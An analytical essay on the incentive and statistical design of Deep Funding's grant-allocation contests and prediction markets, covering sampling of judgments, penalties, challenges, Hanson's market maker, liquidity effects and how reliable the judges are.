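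Large penalties also hit honest competitors when the judges are noisy. If judges mistake 1% of honest answers for corrupt ones, a competitor who gives only honest answers should expect one penalty in a sample of 100. The error rate for obvious spam may be low enough for large penalties to work. But honest people often disagree about whether one software library deserves three times as much as another, so a penalty of 10,000 times the gain seems unworkable for such questions.

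Accidental errors cause similar trouble if they are rare. A sample of 100 answers measures average quality fairly well, however many questions the competitor answered. If 10% of its answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers in the sample will usually be between 4% and 16%. But suppose the competitor gave a million answers and 100 of them are disastrous, such as a large grant to a project that steals its users' money. There is a 99% chance that the sample will include none of them. Even if the judges find no disasters in 100 answers, they can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3%, so there could still be almost 30,000 disasters among the million answers.

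The sampling formula is still correct here, because the disasters count in full towards the expected score. But nearly all of their effect comes from the 1% of samples that include one. In the other 99%, a competitor that is slightly better on ordinary questions but occasionally disastrous will look like the best choice.

### How many judgments it takes

Two competitors can be compared by the difference between their scores on each judged question. Both answer the same questions, so the effect of a question being hard for everyone mostly cancels out. The number of judgments needed depends on the average difference relative to the standard deviation of the differences across questions.

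Suppose one competitor is better by a tenth of a standard deviation. To detect this 80% of the time, while accepting the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the organisers need:

(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 785 judgments

The two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference half as large between the competitors would take four times as many judgments. With 100 judgments, the chance of detecting a difference of a tenth falls to about 17%.

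Organisers who only want to choose the better of two competitors need fewer judgments. The better one will have the higher score 84% of the time with 100 judgments and 95% of the time with about 270, and choosing the wrong one does little harm if the two are nearly equal. But with dozens of similar competitors, a weaker one is much more likely to get the top score by luck.

Deep Funding's first trial collected 611 judgments, and its organisers planned to keep a third of them hidden for the final ranking. Even if the comparisons were independent, that third would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth only about 30% of the time. In notes on the programme's open problems, Gasquez lists the low statistical power of the judges' comparisons and the time and money it takes to collect them. One idea in the notes is to choose and reward the final models on only a few well-tested pairs.

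Having several judges assess the same pair would make each verdict more trustworthy, but it would give less evidence about everything else. With 600 judgments, organisers could cover 600 pairs once or 60 pairs ten times each. If the difference between competitors varies as much between pairs as it does between judges of the same pair, the 60 pairs provide about as much information as 109 pairs judged once. A competitor can also do well by luck on a handful of questions, and one Deep Funding leaderboard used only three repositories. Repeating judgments makes sense mainly if a single hasty answer is biased as well as noisy.

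Adding AI ratings can give a more precise estimate from the same number of human judgments. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a model rates every item and people rate a random sample. The estimate corrects the AI ratings by the average gap between the human and AI ratings on the items that have both. This removes any consistent bias in the AI ratings, so a bad AI rater makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

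The number of human ratings saved depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. In Kim's example, the goal is an average as precise as 200 human ratings alone would give. If R² is 0.7 and the AI rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more AI ratings could save at most five more, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. If R² is zero, all 200 human ratings are still needed.

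For a contest, the relevant R² measures how well the AI predicts the difference between two competitors' scores, which is harder than predicting how good an answer looks. If this R² were only 0.1, the number of judgments needed would fall from 785 to about 707 at best. An AI that predicted the difference very well would probably also be a strong competitor.

### Better than a uniform draw?

The organisers can divide the questions into groups and judge some from each, which is called stratified sampling. For example, they might group software projects by type, so that the sample can't consist mostly of wallets by accident. If each group gets judgments in proportion to its size, every question still has the same chance of being judged, and the incentives stay the same as under a uniform draw.

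Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this simple method hard to beat. They used data that people had already judged in full: three collections of human preferences between AI answers, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems, which people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the human judgments, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the full result. They sorted the answers into ten groups with similar scores from an AI rater. With a quarter of the items judged, using the AI scores a second time to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests.

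More ambitious methods send a larger share of some groups of questions to the judges. Under active sampling, the organisers concentrate on questions where an AI prediction is likely to be far from the judges' answer. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives the best rule for estimating an average, which is to make the chance of judging a question proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. A question where the prediction is usually off by 3 points should be three times as likely to be judged as one where it is usually off by 1.

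The sample then contains too many difficult questions, so its plain average is biased. The standard correction is to divide each result by the question's chance of being judged, so a question with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses the same kind of correction when an evaluator draws test questions from a different distribution than the one of interest.

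The gains depend on knowing where the errors are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that active sampling can do worse than uniform sampling when the estimates of uncertainty are poor, and they propose a mixture of the two that never does worse than uniform sampling. When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to their 19 systems, it beat its own uniform version for 18 of them but beat simple stratified sampling for only 4. They also found that a more accurate estimate of each system's quality didn't always make it easier to pick the best system. Kim's calculations likewise suggest modest savings from unequal rates, which reduce the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the AI rater is excellent on one group and nearly useless on another, and by about 2% when the gap is moderate.

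In a contest, a simpler way to find informative questions is to pick those on which the competitors disagree, since judging a question that two competitors answer identically can't show which of them is better. If they agree on 90% of questions, a uniform sample of 785 would contain about 79 disagreements, and judging only disagreements would give the same statistical power with about 72 judgments. Wei Dai's suggestion that forum moderators review the comments on which a trained model and the bettors differ most has this advantage. But judges who see only disagreements never see a mistake that all the competitors share, and colluding competitors can hide a false answer by agreeing on it. Some of the judged questions should therefore be chosen without regard to the submissions.

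When the questions are about how to divide money, it makes sense to judge large grants more often. If there is $1 million to divide and the judges have time for 100 judgments, the organisers could draw 100 of the dollars at random and have the judges examine the grant each one belongs to. A $50,000 grant then comes up five times on average and is almost certain to be judged at least once, while a $100 grant has a 1% chance. The plain average of the results measures accuracy per dollar, which is probably what a funder cares about.

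This also makes deterrence easier. If a corrupt answer diverts a tenth of a grant, the gain is $5,000 on the large grant and $10 on the small one. A penalty of $1,000 each time the grant is drawn offsets both gains, because the expected penalties are also $5,000 and $10. But the sizes used for the draw must come from something competitors can't change, such as the previous round. If they came from the current submissions, a competitor could use a single answer to deprive a project of money and make the judges unlikely to look at it.

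Judges could also choose their own questions. They would know more about the projects they picked, and busy experts might be more willing to take part. However, they would mostly pick projects they have heard of, and competitors would learn to focus on those projects. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely a judge was to choose a given question, and for many obscure projects the chance may be zero. Bribing a judge is also more useful when the judge picks the questions. Judges could instead name their areas of expertise and be given random questions from those areas, which would keep most of the benefit.

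### Challenges

Random samples rarely catch a single disastrous answer, but somebody affected by it may well notice and can challenge it by asking the judges to examine it. The challenger usually puts down a deposit. If the judges find that the answer was badly wrong, the challenger gets the deposit back with a reward, which can come out of the competitor's own deposit. If the answer was fine, the challenger loses the deposit, and the organisers can use it to pay the judges.

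With a deposit of $50 and a reward of $200, a challenge is worth making if the challenger thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the answer is bad. A larger deposit discourages frivolous challenges but also excludes people with less money. If there is even a 5% chance that somebody will notice and challenge a corrupt answer, a penalty above 20g is enough to deter it, compared with 10,000g under the random sample alone.

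This works less well when bad answers are rare and nobody finds them by chance. If investigating an answer costs $2 and exposing a bad one earns $200, investigating answers at random is profitable only when more than 1% of them are bad. Among a million answers, nearly 10,000 bad ones could remain without anyone having a financial reason to search. If an AI checker could investigate each answer for 2 cents, that number would fall to about 100.

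Larger penalties for competitors don't solve this. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system produces answers and an AI auditor decides whether to have them examined more closely. Once neither has a reason to change its behaviour, the share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. A harsher penalty for bad answers only makes the auditor check less often. This balance isn't stable, so Agarwal and colleagues had a controller adjust both systems' rewards during training. On programming problems, this reduced made-up or wrong solutions by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. However, the experiment used a small model, and checking whether a program works is much easier than judging whether a grant is fair.

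Another remedy is to plant errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people paid to review an AI system's output, who can either check it or just approve it. If they are paid for each correct result, the payment needed to keep them checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated accuracy-based payments also have to grow without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve this, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass nearly all of them.

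Their solution is to plant a known error in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for finding it. In their simplest example, a reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the effort is 0.5, however accurate the AI is. If the reviewer were instead paid only for correct results, the same effort would take a payment of 50 per task when the AI's error rate is 1%, and 500 when it is 0.1%. The organisers of a challenge system could plant errors for challengers in the same way. The planted errors must look like real ones, or people will learn to search only for the fakes. Blind judges need planted errors less, because they have no AI answer to approve.

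Projects that get too little money also have a strong reason to challenge the result, but nobody has much reason to challenge an overpayment, because the overpaid project benefits and each of the others loses only a little. If the judges are noisy, a project could keep challenging until it got a lucky verdict, so the organisers need to limit repeat challenges.

In the market version of Deep Funding, anyone who thinks a project's weight is wrong can trade against it or pay for the judges to evaluate it, and the judges' verdict can then replace the market's weight. Yeung and colleagues see paid evaluations mainly as a deterrent and expect them to be rare. Under their proposal, anyone who wants to add a project to the list also has to post a bond, and loses it if the market or an evaluator doesn't place the project among the top 128. Confiscated bonds can help pay the judges.

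### When money or trading decides what gets judged

The same proposal also has the judges look at markets with high volatility, which could be a sign of manipulation. This is a sensible use of their time, but it conflicts with the argument that the market's prices are accurate. In several of Deep Funding's markets, a claim on a project pays out only if the judges evaluate that project, so its price reflects the verdict competitors expect *if* the judges evaluate it. Yeung and colleagues argue that this equals the verdict they expect in general, because the organisers choose projects at random and nobody knows in advance which ones. They compare the competitors to students who must study every topic because any of them might be in the exam. Choosing projects because their markets are volatile, or because somebody has paid, breaks the assumption of random selection.

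Take the originality score, the share of a project's money that it keeps instead of passing it on to the software it depends on. Suppose the judges would be equally likely to give a certain project 0.4 or 0.8, so the price should be 0.6. The maintainers know their own code, and they are more likely to pay for an evaluation if they expect a high score. Say that the judges evaluate the project 10% of the time if the score would be 0.8, and 2% of the time if it would be 0.4. The average score among evaluations is then:

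(10 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 12 ≈ 0.73

The claim is worth nothing without an evaluation, so honest and well-informed competitors will trade the price up to 0.73. The project then keeps too much of its money even in the many rounds when no judge evaluates it.

Another weakness of volatility is that the competitors themselves produce it. A competitor with a claim it expects to win can buy and sell repeatedly until the market looks volatile enough for the judges to step in. A competitor that has pushed a price to a false level will try to keep that market calm.

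In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues analysed the same problem in markets that guide decisions. In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers the market thinks more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money by correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A, because otherwise nobody will find out how A would have done. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's figure below 70% so that the manager hires A, even though B is the better choice.

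They proved that strict honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and they divide each score by that chance. An expert's expected reward for a correction then doesn't depend on how likely the option is to be chosen. Their theorem is about choosing actions, but choosing questions for judges has the same structure, because only the chosen item produces a result to score against. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) works out the equivalent for traded claims. A claim that would normally pay $1 has to pay $1 divided by the chance that its option would be chosen.

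For a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being judged, that means a payout of $10,000, so the claim is effectively a lottery ticket. Chen and colleagues showed that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. A practical compromise would be to choose half the questions for judgment uniformly at random and the other half from suspicious markets. Every question would then keep at least half the chance it has under a fully uniform draw, so no payout would have to be more than twice as large as under that draw. The organiser would have to fix the rule for turning volatility into a probability in advance, so that everyone could calculate the chances afterwards.

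Deep Funding's proposal divides the payout equally among the evaluated projects, which is right only if every project had the same chance of being evaluated. If the organisers adjusted the payouts for unequal chances, the total would be correct on average but too high in some rounds and too low in others. They would have to keep a reserve to cover the difference or scale all the payouts to fit, and scaling would bring back a small bias.

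Paid evaluations are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how likely someone was to pay. A payment could buy a higher chance of evaluation, say 20% instead of 1%, rather than a guarantee, and the market could divide payouts by whichever chance applied. It would be simpler to accept every paid request but use the verdict only to correct that project's grant, and to settle all bets on a separate random sample. The maintainers in the example could still pay to have a low score corrected, but a claim on their project would no longer be more likely to pay out when the verdict was going to be high.

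## Markets in which competitors stake money

Deep Funding began as a prize contest, but its designers now want competitors to bet money on the judges' answers. A competitor no longer has to submit a weight for every project and instead buys claims on those it considers undervalued. The judges' answers determine what the claims pay.

Yeung and colleagues expect staking to discourage builders from entering many models, because a builder must put money behind each one and loses money on the bad ones. Competitors in a market can also specialise. The contest asked for weights for all 45 projects, but in a market someone who only knows compilers can trade claims on compilers and ignore the rest. The organisers don't need to find a new prize for each round, since winnings come partly from other competitors' stakes.

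The organisers still spend money, because someone has to fund the market's liquidity, the pool of money and claims that competitors trade against. In the trial round they put in about $44,000 and got about $38,000 back. Their update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, treats the loss of about $6,000 as the cost of information, assuming that the final prices are closer to the judges' answers than the starting prices were.

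### What a claim pays

The simplest market is the one for originality scores, which set how much of its money a project keeps. Each project has two claims, UP, which pays the judges' score, and DOWN, which pays 1 minus that score. If the judges give a project 0.80, UP pays 80 cents and DOWN pays 20 cents. A competitor that expects a score above the current price of UP buys UP, and one that expects a lower score buys DOWN.

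An UP and a DOWN together always pay $1. Anyone can exchange $1 for a pair, or a pair for $1, which keeps the sum of the two prices close to $1. If UP sold for 70 cents and DOWN for 40, people would get pairs for $1 and sell them for $1.10 until the sum fell back to about $1.

The judges will score only some of the projects, so the bets on the others have to be unwound. The obvious way is to refund them. Yeung and colleagues use tokens instead, which work like this when the judges answer 5 questions out of 16:

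1. A competitor deposits $1 and receives one token for each of the 16 questions.
2. It exchanges its token for a question it has a view on for UP or DOWN claims on that question.
3. The judges answer five questions. A token for one of those is now worth 20 cents, and a token for any other question is worth nothing.
4. UP and DOWN claims on the five questions divide those 20 cents according to the judges' score.

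A competitor that never trades gets its $1 back, because it holds all five of the valuable tokens. So does one that traded only on a question the judges skipped. Its claims on that question become worthless, but its other tokens make up for them. Two related sets of instructions are therefore consistent, though they seem to conflict. Seer's *Conditional Markets*, the guide to the platform that hosts Deep Funding's markets, says that claims redeem for zero if their condition fails. *Movie Score Predictions*, from a test with movie ratings that the blockchain arbitration project Kleros ran on Seer, says there is "no profit, no loss" on movies that the judge doesn't watch.

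Competitors pay for UP with tokens that have value only if the judges answer the question, so the chance of an answer cancels out of the price. The price then reflects only the score that competitors expect if the judges answer.

The main market divides the money among projects and has one claim per project. Each claim pays the share that the judges give its project, and since the shares add up to 1, a full set of claims always pays $1. Another kind of market divides the money a project does not keep among its dependencies, and a full set of its claims pays only if the judges examine that project's dependencies. In the organisers' example, the program go-ethereum has a price of 0.1 in the main market and so receives $35,000 out of $350,000. With an originality score of 0.8, it keeps $28,000, and its dependencies share the other $7,000.

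### Hanson's automated market maker

In a market with 98 projects and a few dozen competitors, somebody who wants to buy a claim will often find no seller. An automated market maker solves this with a formula that always offers a price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built the best-known one from a proper scoring rule. The market has a single public forecast, which anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so anyone who makes the forecast worse loses money.

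In the sum of these payments, every forecast except the first and last cancels out. If one competitor moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and another moves it from 0.6 to 0.8, the sponsor pays them the same total it would pay one competitor for moving it from 0.5 to 0.8. A competitor therefore gains nothing by splitting a purchase among ten accounts.

The same rule can be written as a price list. Let qᵢ be the number of claims on outcome i that the market maker has sold, and let b be a number that the sponsor chooses. The cost function is:

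C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A buyer pays the value of C after the purchase minus its value before. The price of one more claim on outcome i, for a very small purchase, is:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Every purchase raises the price of that claim and lowers the others, and the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose b is 100, an UP claim costs 0.60, and a competitor expects the judges to give a score of 0.80. It can buy until the price reaches any level it likes:

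| Price where it stops | Claims bought | Total cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.80 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 9.15 |
| 0.90 | 179.2 | 138.6 | 4.7 |

A competitor that expects each claim to pay 0.80 does best by buying until the price reaches 0.80, because every claim after that costs more than it expects to get back. A competitor that trades once and has enough money should therefore move the price to its honest expectation. Its expected profit also measures how much better its forecast is than the old price. In markets that set prices differently, a better forecast can fail to earn a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports that forecasters who are, on average, more accurate than the market routinely fail to profit.

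If the judges answer only one question in ten and the organisers refund the other bets, the expected profit falls to about 0.9, while 69.3 stays tied up until the end of the round. At 5% a year, that money would earn about 0.9 in three months, so if the round lasts longer than that, the competitor would do better to leave the money in the bank. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated this problem with AI traders and found that extending a market from four days to two years reduced its accuracy and the volume of trade. Kleros took deposits in a currency that earns interest, which offsets much of the interest lost by tying up money.

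The tokens also help, but mostly competitors that trade on every question. Suppose there are 100 questions, the judges answer ten, and the trade above is available on all of them. With refunds, a competitor would need 6,930 to make every trade and would expect to earn about 92, a return of 1.3%. With tokens, a deposit of 69.3 covers all 100 trades and earns 9.15 on average, a return of 13%. A specialist that understands only one question has to make the same deposit and can expect to earn 9 cents. Competitors can therefore specialise, but they earn little by it unless they can sell their other 99 tokens, and Yeung and colleagues see no need to provide liquidity for that.

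If all n prices start equal, the market maker can lose at most b ln n of the sponsor's money. With b at 100, that is 69.3 for two outcomes and 458 for 98 projects. It would lose that much only if the judges gave everything to one project after competitors had pushed its price almost to 1. Hanson advises starting from the sponsor's best estimates instead. This lowers the expected loss but raises the maximum loss, because the judges might give everything to a project that started at a very low price.

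Many commercial prediction markets have no such formula and instead match buyers with sellers in an order book, usually a separate one for each outcome. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, reconstructed the order books of 16,036 events on Polymarket and found that the cost of buying one claim on every outcome rose with the number of outcomes, although the full set never pays more than $1. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two kinds of market and found that Hanson's rule gave more accurate forecasts, especially on questions that attracted little trading. Questions about most software libraries would probably attract little trading too.

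### Can prices be better than the judges?

Yeung and colleagues make the bolder argument that the market's prices can be more accurate than the judgments that settle the bets. Like a good submission, a price should filter out errors that nobody can predict, as well as any biases that competitors don't know about.

Competitors can learn a lot about those biases, though. Besides the comparisons from the trial, the organisers have published examples from one of their best judges. They have also named the three people who decide which judgments count, all of whom favour judgments with a well-argued rationale. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes an AI-based set of weights that the organisers developed to help judges vote. If competitors can reproduce those weights, they can predict the judges' bias, and the filter will pass it into the price. Publishing this information makes the judging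 more accountable but weakens this argument for the market.

Competitors also need to know something about the projects that the judges don't, and their errors need to be reasonably independent. In the model in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017), the error from traders' imperfect information disappears as the number of traders grows. This may not hold for AI competitors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded on 50 questions under Hanson's rule, and they tended to be all right or all wrong together. By the usual formula, N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about 2.

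Even well-informed competitors may not trade on everything they know. Zang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that economists dispute whether a market price equals the traders' average belief, and that strategic traders may hold back information or bluff. For example, a competitor who thinks a price should rise could first sell to push it down, wait for others to follow, and then buy at the lower price.

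Noise in the judges' scores also distorts prices, even if nobody can predict it. In the trade above, suppose the scores vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The competitor's profit then has a standard deviation of about 20, more than twice its expected profit. A cautious competitor will therefore buy fewer claims, leaving the price below its own estimate. Spreading money over many questions reduces this risk if the judges answer enough of them.

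The movie test gives a little evidence of how well a market can predict a judge's ratings. The judge, Clément Lesaege, is one of Deep Funding's designers. He rated five of 16 movies, and each rating was the percentage of his previously rated movies that he liked less. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports that the market's prices, set by 113 traders, were off by 32 points on average. Predictions from Criticker, a movie rating site, were off by 38, and those from ChatGPT with only public information by 42. The market did worse than Lesaege's own ChatGPT, which had his tastes and past ratings in its memory and was off by 19.

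The prices were too high for four of the five movies. Kleros attributes this to Lesaege remembering, and therefore rating, mostly movies he liked, which made the comparison tougher for new ones. The selection probably contributed too, because three of the movies were chosen for having the highest prices, and when prices are noisy, the highest ones are likely to be too high. The prices of those three were off by 37 to 47 points and those of the other two by 17 and 15, but five movies are too few to settle much.

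With grants, there is also no way to observe what a project is really worth and check whether the price or the panel came closer. In notes on the programme, Gasquez asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly according to the judges' comparisons. This is a good question for the main market, where those comparisons are meant to connect all the projects and so already give each one a weight. A second, larger panel could help answer it. If its judgments were closer to the prices than to the first panel's weights, the market would be removing noise. A market is easier to justify for the thousands of dependencies that no judge will look at.

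### How liquidity affects the final price

In Hanson's formula, b determines how much money it takes to move a price. Moving it from 0.60 to 0.80 costs 6.9 if b is 10, 69 if b is 100, and 693 if b is 1,000. A rich competitor could afford that move in all three cases. A competitor with only 69 to spend could raise the price from 0.60 to just 0.63 if b were 1,000, but almost to 1 if b were 10, even if it knew nothing.

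The GG24 organisers acknowledge this problem. They use a different automated market maker, adapted from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, and say that the amount of liquidity has an "undue influence" on the final weights. Prices barely move when there is too much liquidity and swing sharply when there is too little. When the organisers wrote their update, competitors had placed about $1,500 in trades on markets that would determine how $350,000 was divided. The starting prices came from the model that won the trial contest, so a project that attracts no trades keeps the weight that model gave it.

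Dudík and colleagues show that no setting of b avoids both problems. In their model, traders dislike risk, so a market maker with a larger b pulls the final price further from the one traders would reach among themselves. When b is small, this bias is roughly proportional to b. However, a smaller b makes prices settle more slowly, because each trade moves them further towards the latest trader's opinion. If the market has to close on a fixed date, this delay can be as harmful as the bias.

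The organisers would like to try a version of Hanson's rule in which liquidity grows with the amount of trading, so that prices could move easily at first and less easily later. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) explains that a market maker can't combine this adaptive liquidity with two other useful properties, a cost that depends only on where a series of trades starts and ends, and a full set of claims that always costs $1. In the adaptive version, a full set no longer always costs $1, so the organisers would have to rescale its prices before using them to divide money.

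### Arriving early and having money

Hanson's rule pays for improving on the current price, so the competitor that arrives first can take most of the profit. Suppose again that b is 100, the price starts at 0.60, and the judges will give 0.80 on average. A competitor with a mediocre model estimates 0.75 and buys until the price reaches that. A competitor with a perfect model arrives later and moves the price to 0.80. The first can expect to earn 8.45 and the second 0.70, about a twelfth as much.

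Rewarding the early competitor is reasonable if they did work that nobody else would have done. But when everyone can see that a starting price is wrong, the reward mostly goes to whoever has the fastest bot. Gasquez, who competed in both the contest and the market, thinks good modellers may stay away because time of entry matters more than a good model. The organisers could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting orders for a day and filling them all at one price. The end of trading is also a weak point, because nobody has time to correct a false price set in the last minute.

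Competitors with little capital can still profit. With only 5 to spend in the same market, a competitor that correctly expects 0.80 would earn about 1.6 on average, a much higher return per dollar than 9.15 on 69.3. But it would move the price only from 0.60 to 0.62, so its knowledge would hardly affect the grant. Supporters can reply that staking more money on a forecast shows confidence, and that accurate competitors gain influence as they get richer. That argument holds if competitors earned their money from past forecasts, but money from any other source moves the price just as much.

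The organisers lend capital to people who have none so that they can take part. Seer gives trading credits to builders with good results, who keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left. This brings back some of the contest's bad incentives. A builder who stakes a $50 credit on a fair double-or-nothing bet has an expected gain of $25, even without knowing anything about the projects. As in the contest, anyone who could collect credits under several names would also have a reason to enter many times. Kleros limited its main $25 credits to conference attendees and people who had passed an identity check.

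Contests still have a use here, and the GG24 organisers set aside $25,000 for one to help them find builders who deserve trading credits.

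## How reliable the human judges are

Prizes, mixture weights and market payouts all depend on the judges' answers. Judges can be noisy, answering the same question differently from one week to the next. They can share a bias, such as overrating projects they have heard of. They can also disagree about values. For example, one judge may care most about Ethereum's security and another about attracting new developers.

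Under squared error, a competitor's expected penalty is the squared distance between its prediction and the panel's average answer, plus the variance of the judges' answers. A bias the judges share moves the average, while noise and differing values both add to the variance.

Noise and disagreement among judges add the same amount to everyone's expected penalty, so the best report stays the same, but it becomes harder to see who is ahead. Suppose competitor P predicts the panel's average ratio exactly on every pair, while Q is always off by a factor of 1.5. If judges' answers scatter around the average by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation), it takes about 92 judgments to detect P's lead 80% of the time. If they scatter by a factor of 4, it takes 367. The best-fitting weights in Deep Funding's trial still missed the published judgments by a factor of nearly 8, and scatter that large would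 require about 800 judgments.

Collecting more judgments averages out noise, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about values. When judges disagree about values, the result depends on who is on the panel, even if the panel is large.

With a shared bias, the competitor who predicts it still gets the best score, and collecting more judgments only makes its win more certain.

Studies of Deep Funding's judges have mostly compared them with each other. This measures each judge's inconsistency and the disagreement between judges together, without separating them. Asking the same judge the same question twice would measure inconsistency alone. Neither method reveals a bias that the judges share.

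### How often the judges agree

Some comparisons in the trial were between main projects, which Ethereum relies on directly and which are all fairly important. Others were between those projects' software dependencies, which range from critical libraries to small scripting tools. By the end of March 2025, 30 judges had made 402 comparisons of main projects, and 21 judges had made 209 comparisons of dependencies.

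Few of these pairs had more than one judge. Among the 60 pairs of main projects with exactly two judges, both judges picked the same project 63% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 51% to 74%). Among 28 such pairs of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time (roughly 73% to 96%). Judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so agreement on the main projects may be barely better than chance.

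If all the pairs were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each judge takes the panel's usual side about 76% of the time. If the other 24% is noise, five judges per pair would help, because a majority of the five would take the usual side 90% of the time. But if the 24% comes from a minority with different values, five judges would only outvote that minority more reliably.

The 89% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a critical library is easy to tell from a scripting tool. Most competitors will get such pairs right too, so these judgments do little to separate good competitors from bad ones. Judges can also agree without being right. If two judges have heard of only one of the projects, they will probably both choose it.

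Gasquez analysed 407 comparisons by 37 judges and found that 78.5% of the pairs had only one judge. When a pair had more than one, the judges were unanimous 58% of the time. This is about what we would expect from the 63% agreement rate, since three judges are less likely than two to all agree. The six busiest judges made 28% of the comparisons, so their opinions have a large effect on the results.

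Gasquez also found that no judge preferred A to B, B to C, and then C to A, but the judges had few chances to contradict themselves in this way. The median judge made 12 comparisons, and 45 projects form 990 possible pairs. Twelve random pairs have only about a 2% chance of including all three pairs from at least one trio of projects.

### Why the counts differ

Sources give at least six figures for the number of comparisons in the trial:

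| Comparisons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 611 | Main projects and dependencies, up to the end of March 2025 |
| About 650 | The first phase of about nine months, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict* |
| 700 | The organisers' round figure in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* |
| 628 | The rows the organisers have published |
| 407 | The rows used for training and the public leaderboard |
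| 374 | The comparisons duemelin used after keeping only the 45 projects in the contest |

When a reader asked about the gap between 700 and 407, the organisers replied that the 407 did not include the comparisons used for the final ranking. They were also holding back more, which they planned to release after the contest then under way ended.

The reported number of judges also varies. The total of 51 given for the 611 comparisons is the sum of 30 and 21, so people who answered both kinds of question may have been counted twice. That could be why Niemerg gives 45.

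### Does longer thought help?

People who designed the trial disagreed about whether a judge should spend five seconds or ten minutes on a pair. Judges spent a median of 2.8 minutes on pairs of main projects and 1.3 minutes on pairs of dependencies. These times run from one answer to the next, so they include typing an explanation and any interruptions.

Taking longer did not clearly improve judges' decisions. For main projects, the time a judge took did not correlate with the ratio they gave. When two judges compared the same pair of dependencies, the slower one usually gave a smaller ratio but rarely chose a different project. The analyst who produced these figures suggested encouraging judges to make more decisions, and faster.

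The evidence for that advice is weak. People probably spend longer on pairs they find hard, which could hide a benefit from thinking longer. The analysis also looked at how the answers differed, not at which were better. A fairer test would give judges random time limits and compare their answers with the considered verdict of a larger panel. Contrary to that advice, the GG24 organisers tell judges to expect 2 to 20 minutes per question, and they prefer a few well-explained judgments to many without reasons.

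### Judging how much better

Niemerg found that judges disagreed in 40% of cases about which project should rank higher, close to the 37% implied by the earlier analysis. Niemerg thinks some of this disagreement comes from different views about what Ethereum should value, and some from the difficulty of an unfamiliar task that judges did without training or tools.

The ratios look less reliable than the order. The gap between the median stated ratio of 5 and the reconciled 1.8 may be partly due to the software, which gave judges no guidance on what ratio was reasonable and accepted anything up to 1,024. The judge who rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix may have made a mistake, or may have believed that little else matters without a programming language. Gasquez found that individual judges were also inconsistent. For example, a judge might say that A is worth 3 times B and B is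 worth twice C, but that A is worth only twice C, when the first two answers imply 6 times.

This is an argument for asking judges only which project matters more. The GG24 organisers considered this and would like to see a pilot, but they kept the ratios for now. They worried that without them, the money would be spread too evenly, which would reward projects for splitting their code into several repositories.

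Originality scores, which set the share of its grant that a project keeps, have a different problem, which is that contestants can predict them more accurately by matching the judges' average score, without ranking the projects any better. In *Field Notebook*, a GG24 contestant describes working out that average, about 0.77, from the average error that a submission of zero for every project would have, since the two are equal. The organisers' baseline estimates averaged 0.51. Raising them to an average of 0.77, without changing their order, cut the error from 0.29 to 0.14. A new ranking by AI raters with the same average did worse, at 0.18.

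Most of the gain therefore came from knowing how generous the judges were, which doesn't show whether they were too generous. The projects may really be that original, or judges who saw the contest's guide, which gives 0.8 as the score for a mostly original project, may have treated 0.8 as the normal answer.

### What Verdict changed

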